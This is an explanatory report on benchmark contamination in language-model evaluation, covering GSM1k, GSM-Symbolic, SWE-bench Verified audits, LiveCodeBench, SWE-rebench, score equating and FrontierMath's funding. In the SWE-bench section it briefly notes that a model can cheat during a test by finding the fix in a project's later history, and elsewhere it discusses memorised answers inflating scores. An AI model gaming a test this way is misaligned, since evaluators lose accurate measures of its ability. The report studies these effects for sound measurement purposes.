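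*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of maths problems that Scale AI paid people to write. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and had to invent a new one that took just as many. The writers could not use chatbots or reword the examples.

Another person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team dropped the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check, and 1,375 of those passed a final review. The new answers tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, so the team discarded another 170 problems to match the two sets, leaving 1,205. The work cost about $180,000 in total, or roughly $150 for each problem kept.

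The team checked in several ways how closely the new set, GSM1k, matched GSM8K. Nineteen people looked at groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. The new set may be slightly easier, though 14 people are too few to be sure. The team also tested two models whose training text was older than GSM8K. The models' scores on the two sets barely differed, but this is weak evidence because one model, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either.

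#### Which models lost points

Some models did much worse on the new problems. Yi-6B-Chat, a small Chinese model, had the largest drop, from 43.7% to 35.7%. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B trained for mathematics, fell from 82.6% to 75.4%. The strongest models of the time scored about the same on both sets. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on the old problems and 92.9% on the new ones, and Claude 3 Opus went from 80.2% to 82.4%.

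Small differences can arise by chance, because each set is only a sample of the problems that its writers might have produced. For a model that gets about 90% right, the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √[0.9 × 0.1 × (1/1,205 + 1/1,319)] = 0.023,

or about 2.3 percentage points. For a model that gets half of them right, it is 3.9 points.

By this standard, 17 of the 63 models in the paper's main results lost more than chance would easily explain, and two gained more. Chance alone would produce one or two such losses and one or two such gains, so it seems to explain the gains but not most of the losses.

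The prompt also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with different worked examples in the prompt and a slightly different answer format. The drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, which is within the margin. For a DeepSeek model designed for mathematics, a gain of 3.1 points became a drop of 6.4. That model's GSM8K score was 18.7% with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, so the first score probably reflected its formatting more than its arithmetic.

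#### Was it memorisation?

A model that has memorised the test should assign unusually high probability to the exact text of the questions. Zhang and colleagues calculated this probability for each model whose output probabilities they could obtain and compared it with the size of the drop. The rank correlation between the two was a modest 0.36.

Math-Shepherd was an exception, with one of the largest drops even though it did not assign the test's text an especially high probability. Its developers had used another model to grade its reasoning step by step, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grading passed on information about the right solutions. Developers might also cause a drop by training on problems that resemble the benchmark, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it. The Llemma models were also exceptions, because they showed hardly any drop even though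 their published training data included a few GSM8K problems.

Strong models may have shown only small drops because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large's score did not drop but those of most of the company's smaller models did, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model. Their explanation also fits the formula k(1 − a) for the gain from memory. A strong model can have memorised as many answers as a weak one without showing a measurable drop, because it could solve most of the problems without memorising them.

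### New numbers from templates

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used templates like the one for the toys. The team, mostly at Apple, chose 100 problems from the GSM8K test set and wrote a template for each, with conditions that made the answer a whole number. A computer then produced 50 versions of each template, or 5,000 problems. The team read 10 versions of each template and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

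Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and most did worse on the rewritten problems. Changing only the names had a small effect on scores, while changing the numbers had a larger one. They suggested that the original problems were in some models' training data. They also hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate the steps in their training data.

Several models took both renewed tests, so their results can be compared:

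| Model | Change on GSM1k | Change on GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −6.3 points | −11.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | −6.2 | +0.6 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | −4.4 | −6.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | −2.5 | −11.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini (128k) | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| GPT-4o | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Phi-2's score dropped on both tests, and GPT-4o's dropped on neither. Llama 3 8B Instruct's score dropped on GSM1k but not when the original problems were given new numbers. If the model had memorised many of the answers, its score should have dropped on both tests. The drop on GSM1k may have come partly from the prompt, since it shrank when the prompt changed.

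#### The dispute about statistics

GSM-Symbolic compares 5,000 new problems with only 100 originals. For a model that gets 90% of the originals right, the 95% margin of error on that score alone is about 6 points. For one that gets 75% right, it is more than 8. Most of the reported drops are smaller than these margins.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in the ICLR Blogposts article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, tested each model's change in score and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did better. Two of these four results may be unreliable, because the table from Mirzadeh and colleagues gives Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B exactly the same GSM-Symbolic scores as their instruction-tuned versions, although their GSM8K scores differ. This looks like a copying error. If so, only the significant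 results for Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct remain.

Most of the changes in score are drops, so together they could still form a pattern. Ivanova and colleagues checked this with seven models, each from a different family. The overall drop was just significant when they chose the largest model from each family (P = 0.047) and just short of significance when they chose the smallest (P = 0.078).

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that truly understood a problem would solve every version of it, so there should be almost no random variation to allow for. In their own test, they had checked whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as exact.

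Solving a problem with one set of names and failing with another is a fair reason not to call a model reliable, but it is not evidence of memorisation. A model that has never seen the problem will also get some versions right and others wrong if the problem is hard for it. If it happened to solve the original, its average score on the other versions will probably be lower.

A better analysis uses the fact that each new problem comes from a known original. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and fitted the equation

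log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × new + u.

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, "new" is 1 for a generated problem and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty of the template. Because u accounts for differences in difficulty between templates, b measures the effect of the new names and numbers more precisely. The effect was significant for 8 of the 20 models, compared with about one expected by chance.

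That is more than the earlier critics found, but far fewer than the original paper implied. The other 12 models may still have memorised some answers, since 100 original problems are too few to rule out a small effect.

#### Harder arithmetic

New numbers can also make a problem harder. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the ranges in the published template for the toy problem exclude some of the original values. The original total is 62, but the new totals run from 100 to 500, and the tube holds 85 to 200 balls instead of 14.

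To estimate the effect, they measured how often two models made mistakes when adding numbers of various lengths, then calculated each model's chance of getting all three sums in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5 Mini, the chance was 86.6% with numbers close to the original and 82.1% with the published ranges. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. However, the calculation covers only one template, and others may have kept closer to the original numbers.

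Długosz and colleagues looked at all of them. They measured the size of the numbers in each problem as

γ = Σ log₁₀ n,

where n stands for each whole number written in digits. For the original toy problem γ is about 5.1, and for the version with 231 toys it is about 7.0. Numbers in the generated problems were larger overall, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. When Długosz and colleagues added γ to their equation, the effect of the new versions stopped being significant for four of the eight models.

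The researchers also asked the models to write a short Python program for each problem, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop was then no longer significant, which suggests that it had set up the problems correctly but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

Arithmetic does not explain every case. Mirzadeh and colleagues extracted the sums that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a typical problem has three sums and any error spoils the answer, this would lower the score by

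0.989³ − 0.983³ = 0.017,

or 1.7 points, whereas the model's score fell by 7.9. Długosz and colleagues also found that larger numbers made no significant difference to this model, and concluded that it was relying on patterns from its training. But its drop stopped being significant when they merely reworded the worked examples in the prompt, so it may have been sensitive to the format instead.

#### Faulty problems

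Scores can also drop because of mistakes in the new problems. An error in a GSM-Symbolic template can spoil all 50 versions, or only those in which certain numbers make the story impossible. The rule that at least two models must solve each problem catches many wrong answer keys, but not problems that can reasonably be read in two ways.

Mistakes in the old problems can make memorisation harder to detect. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites an error rate of 5% for GSM8K. At that rate, a perfect solver would score about 95% on GSM8K and 100% on an error-free replacement, and this 5-point gain could hide an equally large drop from memorisation. But the faulty problems can also reveal memorisation, because a model that gives an incorrect official answer has probably seen it.

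### Newer models and irrelevant details

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested models on problems with an added clause that sounded relevant but should not affect the answer. This test attracted more attention than the one that changed the numbers. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. With the added clauses, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%.

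*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 GSM-Symbolic problems. The models' scores fell about as much on these problems as in the original paper.

However, many of the clauses were ambiguous. One problem gave a price and added that the item had been on sale for €12 the month before, so it was unclear which price to use. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

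Faulty items therefore probably explain much of the famous drop, at least for these models. But an AI model decided which clauses were irrelevant, and an AI reviewer will keep the ones that AI models find easy to dismiss, so other models are likely to pass. A second AI reviewer kept 36% of the clauses, while the first kept 12%, so the line between relevant and irrelevant clauses is uncertain, although the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Human reviewers would have made the result more convincing.

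Problems like these no longer reveal much about memorisation in leading models, because GPT-4o solved about 95% of them in 2024. Researchers now need harder questions to detect it.

### Generators for other subjects

*MATH-Perturb*, a benchmark from 2025, tests models on competition mathematics problems that have been changed. It has two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one that needs a different method. On the hard versions, o1-mini's score fell by about 16 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's by about 13. Some models used the original method even though it no longer worked, as in the middle column of the toy table. But a problem that needs a new method may also be harder for someone who has never seen the original, so memorised methods may not account for the whole drop.

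DyVal, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates problems from scratch. A program builds a random network of steps, each combining the results of earlier ones, and turns it into a question in words. For arithmetic, the steps might be to add two numbers and then multiply the result by a third. Adding more steps makes the question harder. The program computes the answer as it builds the network, so the answer key should be right, but the questions are more artificial than those in a school textbook.

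Templates and random networks work best where a formula gives the answer. Islam and colleagues wanted questions on subjects such as finance, so they built FLAME, which uses AI models to write multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sets out a chain of reasoning based on the chapter, then writes a question that requires it. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, checks each step, and the two revise or discard faulty questions. FLAME leaves out the textbook's own exercises, which other models may have seen.

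The system produced 1,854 questions on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance for $515, or about 28 cents each, compared with $150 for a GSM1k problem. The $515 excludes the 118 hours that two experts spent checking samples. In random samples, they found three wrong answers among 100 machine learning questions and none among 102 finance questions. This is encouraging, but only 22 of the 102 finance questions were on personal finance, so the true error rate for that subject could still be as high as 13%.

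The questions were difficult for the models of early 2026. Of the 12 that Islam and colleagues tested, the best got about 72% right in machine learning, 68% in corporate finance and 50% in personal finance. The two models that wrote and checked the questions were among the 12 and may have had an advantage, since a model is unlikely to approve a question if the given answer differs from its own.

### Does rewriting keep the test the same?

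Islam and colleagues also tested FLAME for memorisation by hiding a wrong option and asking models to supply it. Three leading models succeeded much less often than on older benchmarks, as one would expect with questions written after the models had finished training. This result does not show that the questions will stay uncontaminated once they are public, although the system can easily generate more.

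Testing resistance properly requires deliberately contaminating a model, then checking whether rewriting the questions removes its advantage. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) did this for 20 ways of rewriting benchmarks, using 10 models and five benchmarks, and measured the fidelity and resistance of each method. Fidelity is high if a clean model gets the same questions right before and after the rewriting. Resistance is high if a model gets the same rewritten questions right before and after it is contaminated. Both measures compare results question by question, because a model's average score may stay the same even if rewriting makes some questions easier and others harder.

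None of the 20 methods was significantly more resistant than the unchanged benchmark across all five benchmarks, and none combined high resistance with high fidelity. The two goals conflict. A light paraphrase barely changes the question, but in LeakScale a memorised answer was just as useful after paraphrasing. A thorough rewrite makes the memorised answer useless, but it may also change the question's difficulty or the skill it tests.

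This is a strong reason to distrust an untested rewritten benchmark, but it does not rule out writing new questions from scratch, as in GSM1k. Because these questions have no individual originals, their writers have to match the new set to the old one as a whole, with the same distribution of steps and answer sizes. They then have to check the match on people or on models known not to have seen the original questions.

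### Learning the generator

A template can produce a huge number of problems and still be easy to learn. If the blocks, animals and rings in the toy problem each number from 5 to 100, and the balls from 85 to 200, there are

96 × 96 × 96 × 116 ≈ 103 million

versions. Memorising the answers would be hopeless, but one formula solves all of them. GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates, so a model could in principle pass with about 100 formulas and a way of recognising which one applies.

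Randomly drawn letters don't have this weakness, because someone who knows exactly how the computer chooses them still has to see each letter to name it. In word problems, every answer follows from the question by a rule, so the number of possible versions is a poor guide to how well a generator protects the test.

Whether a model has learned a skill or only how to answer one generator's questions depends on how much of the skill the generator covers. If a generator produces random additions of three-digit numbers, a model that has learned to answer all of them has learned three-digit addition. But the 100 formulas cover only a small part of what people mean by solving word problems.

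Researchers can check whether a model has learned more than how to solve one generator's problems by training it on those problems and testing it on something else. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems from 50 templates, each with one clause more than the standard GSM-Symbolic problems. The model improved slightly on other templates of the same kind, which suggests it learned something about that type of problem, but it did worse on problems with two extra clauses. Zhu and colleagues had a more favourable result with DyVal, where training on generated problems also improved models' scores on existing benchmarks. Those benchmarks' questions came from elsewhere, so the gain is harder to attribute to familiarity with the generator.

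An evaluator who uses templates can apply the same test by keeping some of them secret. If a model does well on public templates with new numbers but much worse on equally hard secret templates, it has learned the public ones. The evaluator could not detect this by changing only the numbers, because a formula memorised for a template would still give the right answer.

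## Programming tests refilled with newer problems

A template can generate new school mathematics problems because a formula gives the answer to every version, but no formula will produce a realistic bug in a large program along with its repair. Programmers report and fix bugs every day, however, so an evaluator can refill a programming test with problems that did not exist when a model's training ended.

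### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Its makers collected problem reports, and the change that resolved each one, from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets a report and the code as it was before the change, and has to write its own fix. The fix is then run against tests that the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone, and the others check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

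Many of the original tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500, which it called SWE-bench Verified. Developers commonly reported scores on this set when releasing new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were the cause, then stopped reporting scores on the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the models' training data included the tasks, and many of the tests rejected correct fixes. Replacing the tasks with new ones can solve only the first problem.

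#### Evidence of exposure

OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to draw out details that could have come only from the other model's training. A judge model rated the answers, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the official fix, including the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

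OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could reproduce, or how many points this added to its score. The best evidence that exposure helped comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" parameter that wasn't specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, the task's project, had added this parameter around version 4.1. That detail may have come from Django's release notes rather than a copy of the benchmark. The effect on the score is the same, because the notes describe part of the answer.

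#### Evidence of faulty tests

OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task accepted only solutions containing a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once in a mathematics package, and the task described only one of them but tested for all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

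The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. Those 82 tasks are about 16% of all 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test, had put the error rate at 5% to 10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

If nobody could solve those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most 83.6%. But *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from the testing company Vals AI, shows that Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% by September. The model failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

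The model may have remembered the fixes. It may also have guessed what the tests required from the project's naming conventions, since OpenAI described the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and some may only have been difficult. A model can also cheat during the test by finding the fix in the project's later history, so Epoch AI deletes that history. Scores this high can no longer separate the leading models, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new ones.

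#### A replacement with the same fault

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks from Scale AI. It questioned the models in the same way about these tasks and found that they had memorised much less. No model could reproduce a complete fix.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the decision. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated the flagged tasks and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the set. Neither group looked at the 445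 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

Some of the faults made tasks easier. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the set was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. This helps explain how leading models could score 80.3% on a benchmark with about 30% of its tasks broken.

SWE-bench Pro reduced exposure but kept the old way of making tasks. In both benchmarks, the descriptions and tests come from programmers who were writing for colleagues and could clear up any confusion by talking. Newer tasks made this way will probably have similar faults unless someone checks them.

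### Scoring models only on later problems

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses programming contests as a steady supply of new problems. It collects them automatically from three sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and records the date of each contest. The paper covers 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. For each problem, a model writes a program that has to pass a set of tests, about 17 on average.

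Evaluators score a model only on problems released after its training cut-off, the date at which its training text ends. If the model does much better on older problems, it may have learned their solutions in training.

#### The drops that LiveCodeBench found

A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters, released around September 2023, had the largest drop. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May of that year and almost none of those from September. GPT-4o, whose official cut-off was November 2023, also did worse on LeetCode problems from that month onwards.

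Harder problems probably don't explain the DeepSeek result. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models were tested on the same problems, and their scores changed much less from month to month. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly steady, which suggests that its training text included LeetCode problems in particular. DeepSeek's developers had also noticed unusually high scores on the July and August contests.

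However, the fall from 60% to almost zero probably exaggerates the effect. LeetCode supplied 235 problems over 13 months, or about 18 a month, so a single month of hard problems can change a score a lot. The same model solved about 16% of all problems from September onwards across the three sites.

Codestral, a model from the French company Mistral, had a smaller drop. It solved 36.5% of the problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones. If the 511 problems were spread evenly over the 13 months, about 354 were early and 157 late, and the 95% margin on the difference is

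1.96 × √(0.365 × 0.635/354 + 0.283 × 0.717/157) = 0.086,

or 8.6 points. The drop was 8.2 points, so it could be chance.

#### Refilling a test of software repair

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to repairs like those in SWE-bench. The team, from the computing company Nebius, automated the review of tasks because doing it by hand is slow. Their program started with about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and kept those that resolved a single problem report and came with tests. An AI model then read each project's files to work out how to install it, and succeeded for at least one task in 31% of the projects. The program then ran the tests before and after the human fix, and kept a task only if the fix made the failing tests pass without breaking others.

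This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, and the team chose 294 of them for its benchmark. Every model gets the same instructions and tools and attempts each task five times. The public leaderboard marks any result that includes tasks older than the model.

The paper compares seven models on SWE-bench Verified and on new tasks from March and April 2025:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks | Drop in points |
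|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.7 |

Every model did worse on the new tasks, but the drops don't measure the effect of exposure. Engineers had reviewed the old tasks, whereas the automatic method used to collect the new ones lets through some that nobody could solve from the description. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that this can lower scores.

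Comparing the two DeepSeek versions removes most of this difficulty, because both attempted the same tasks, but it gives only weak evidence of exposure. The March version scored 4.5 points higher than the other on SWE-bench Verified and 0.6 points lower on the new tasks, which could mean that it improved only on the older test. However, it also scored 2.6 points higher on a batch of SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025.

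#### Where the two tests stand now

According to systems-analysis.ru (2026), the latest public release of LiveCodeBench as of July 2026 was still version 6, with 1,055 problems up to April 2025. If a model's training text includes material from after that date, the release has no problems newer than that text, so LiveCodeBench is an ordinary public benchmark for that model. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) gives a top score of 90.5%, from Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and the company has archived this test too.

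SWE-rebench has continued to add tasks. AI-Radar's news item *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports 110 new Python tasks for March to May 2026. The software library Harbor lists 860 tasks from the leaderboard, in monthly sets. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) presents a method for collecting tasks in any programming language.

### What a recent date leaves open

#### Old material in new text

*Uncheatable Eval*, from September 2026, goes further than the programming tests and does without questions. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collected fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code that had just come out, then measured how well 80 models could predict it. For a text of n bytes, the score is

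100 × [−Σ log₂ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)] / 8n.

The sum is the loss that developers reduce in training, written with base-2 logarithms. It gives the number of bits an ideal compression program would need using the model's predictions, and 8n is the number of bits in the original text. A score of 6 therefore means the text shrinks to 6% of its original size, so lower is better. On text from July 2026, the models' average scores ranged from 6.0 for Gemma 4 31B to more than 9 for some very small models.

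There is no answer key to leak, but a model may still have been trained on the text. Tan and colleagues conclude from earlier research on contamination that recent publication alone does not show that a test set is uncontaminated. They did not test this themselves, but their reasons are convincing. Publication dates and training cut-offs may be incomplete, and the training data may include another copy of the same text. A news article from July can repeat paragraphs from June, and programmers often copy old code into new files. The risk of contamination also grows every month as developers train new models on the text.

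Predicting new text is also a different ability from solving problems. Models that scored better on technical text tended to do better on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, with a rank correlation of −0.88. But larger models are generally better at both, and MMLU questions have leaked into training data. A newer model may also predict July's news better only because it was trained on June's.

#### Familiar ideas

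A new contest problem can rely on an old method, because problem-setters have a limited stock of techniques, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and reuse them with new stories. If a model recognises the technique and applies it correctly, it has used a skill that the contest is meant to test. But if the new problem is an old one with the names changed, the model only needs to remember the solution, and readers can't detect this from the contest date.

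New software tasks have a similar weakness. A model trained on years of discussions about a project has learned the project's naming habits and common bugs, which also helps it fix bugs reported later. This knowledge is useful to a programmer working on that project, and it inflates the score only as a measure of how the model will do on unfamiliar software. SWE-rebench reduces the problem by using 169 projects in its benchmark instead of 12.

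#### Uncertain cut-off dates

Developers don't always publish a training cut-off, and the date they give may not cover every later stage of training. When they give no date, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date. SWE-rebench always uses release dates for its warnings, which is safer because a model's original training can't include anything from after its release.

The safer rule makes evaluators wait. On the day of its release, a model has no later tasks to attempt, and a month afterwards it may have only a few dozen. The January 2026 edition of SWE-rebench had 48 new tasks. For a model that solves half of them, the 95% margin is

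1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/48) = 0.14,

or 14 points either way. With 110 tasks it is about 9 points. SWE-rebench has since moved from monthly updates to larger batches, which give more precise scores but arrive less often.

### Comparing scores from different editions

Later problems may also be harder or easier than earlier ones. This doesn't affect the ranking of models that take the same edition, but it can distort comparisons between models that take different editions, which people will want to make if a benchmark keeps replacing its problems.

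Suppose model A scores 62% on the spring edition and model B scores 58% on the autumn one. A looks better by 4 points. The evaluator then runs a third model, the reference, on both editions, and it scores 60% in spring and 54% in autumn. The reference model hasn't changed, so the autumn edition seems to be about 6 points harder. B's adjusted score is

58 + (60 − 54) = 64%,

which puts B ahead of A by 2 points. This is equating, the same kind of adjustment that a clinic makes when it moves from one eye chart to another that is slightly easier.

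The calculation assumes that the change of edition shifts every model's score by the same amount, and that the reference model has seen neither edition. Suppose the reference had trained on some of the spring tasks and got 3 of its 60 points from memory. The autumn edition would then be only 3 points harder, B's adjusted score would be 61%, and A would be ahead again. An old model is therefore the best reference, as long as it can still solve a reasonable share of the tasks.

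#### Does every model shift equally?

SWE-rebench allows a check because several models have scores for both its January and February 2026 editions. The January scores below come from AI-Radar (2026), and the February scores come from AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*.

| Model | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
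| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |

Four of the five models gained between 13 and 15 points, so the assumption worked well for them, but GLM-5 gained almost 21. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference, GLM-5's February score would convert to a January score of 62.8 − 13.6 = 49.2%, which is 7 points above its actual score.

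Part of these gains may come from a change in the method. In February, SWE-rebench (2026) removed its limit of 80 steps per task, dropped the worked demonstrations from its prompt, and began naming the functions that some of the tests look for. Any of these changes could have helped GLM-5 more than the other models. To separate the effect of the method from that of the tasks, an evaluator would have to rerun the models on the January tasks with the new method.

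In the 2025 paper by Badertdinov and colleagues, GPT-4.1's score fell by 4.4 points between the January edition and the one for March and April, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose by 3.7. An evaluator using GPT-4.1 as the reference would have called the later edition harder, and one using Maverick would have called it easier. Each edition had only a little over 100 tasks, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Averaging the shift over several reference models would make the adjustment less dependent on any one of them.

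#### Scores near the top of the scale

An equal shift in percentage points can't be right for very strong or very weak models. A model with 97% on the autumn edition would get 103%. Evaluators can avoid this by assuming an equal shift in the log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the share of tasks solved. The reference model's log-odds fall from 0.405 in spring to 0.160 in autumn, a difference of 0.245. Adding 0.245 to B's log-odds gives an adjusted score of 63.8%, almost the same as with the percentage-point shift. But a model with 95% in autumn goes up only to 96%.

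The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, extends this to single tasks:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here P is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and z is the task's difficulty. If two editions share some tasks, or some models have taken both, an evaluator can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together on one scale.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* fits this equation to the results of 134 AI systems on all 500 tasks. The lab set aside a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. Given a random success and a random failure from that fifth, the equation assigns the success a higher chance 94% of the time. So one number for a system's ability and one for a task's difficulty predict the results well, though prediction is easier when the systems range from very weak to very strong. The equation doesn't detect exposure, because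 it rates a task that many models have memorised as easy.

#### Why eye charts need less equating

An eye clinic rarely needs a reference patient, because letter size can be measured physically. A letter on the 20/40 line spans ten minutes of arc on every correctly printed chart, which anyone can check with a ruler and a tape measure. Some letters are harder to recognise than others, but the new charts from Crete needed a correction of only about one letter.

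Programming problems have no such unit. Jain and colleagues sort problems into easy, medium and hard using the difficulty labels from contest sites. Those labels describe how hard the problems are for people. SWE-bench Verified groups its tasks by how long a human programmer would need. In Vals AI's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, solved 73% of the tasks that take under 15 minutes and 14% of those that take one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from August 2026, solved 97% of the short tasks and all of the long ones. Its few failures may be on tasks with faulty tests, and some of the fixes may have been in its training data. A task that takes a programmer ten times as long may be much harder for one model and no harder for another, whereas doubling a letter's height doubles the angle it takes up at every eye.

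## FrontierMath, a mathematics test with private questions

SWE-rebench needs new tasks every few months because anyone can read the old ones. An eye clinic can use the same printed chart for years if it keeps the chart hidden until the test. Epoch AI tried the same approach with FrontierMath, leaving nearly all of its few hundred hard mathematics problems unpublished.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. A model may run Python code while it works. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number.

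A company whose model is tested over the internet receives an exact copy of every question, whereas a patient remembers at most a few lines of an eye chart. One such company also had most of the answers to FrontierMath, because it had paid for the test.

### What OpenAI paid for

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that the model had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email each other about the problems.

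Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and can see them and their solutions. The exception was a set of 50, still in preparation, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the questions. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

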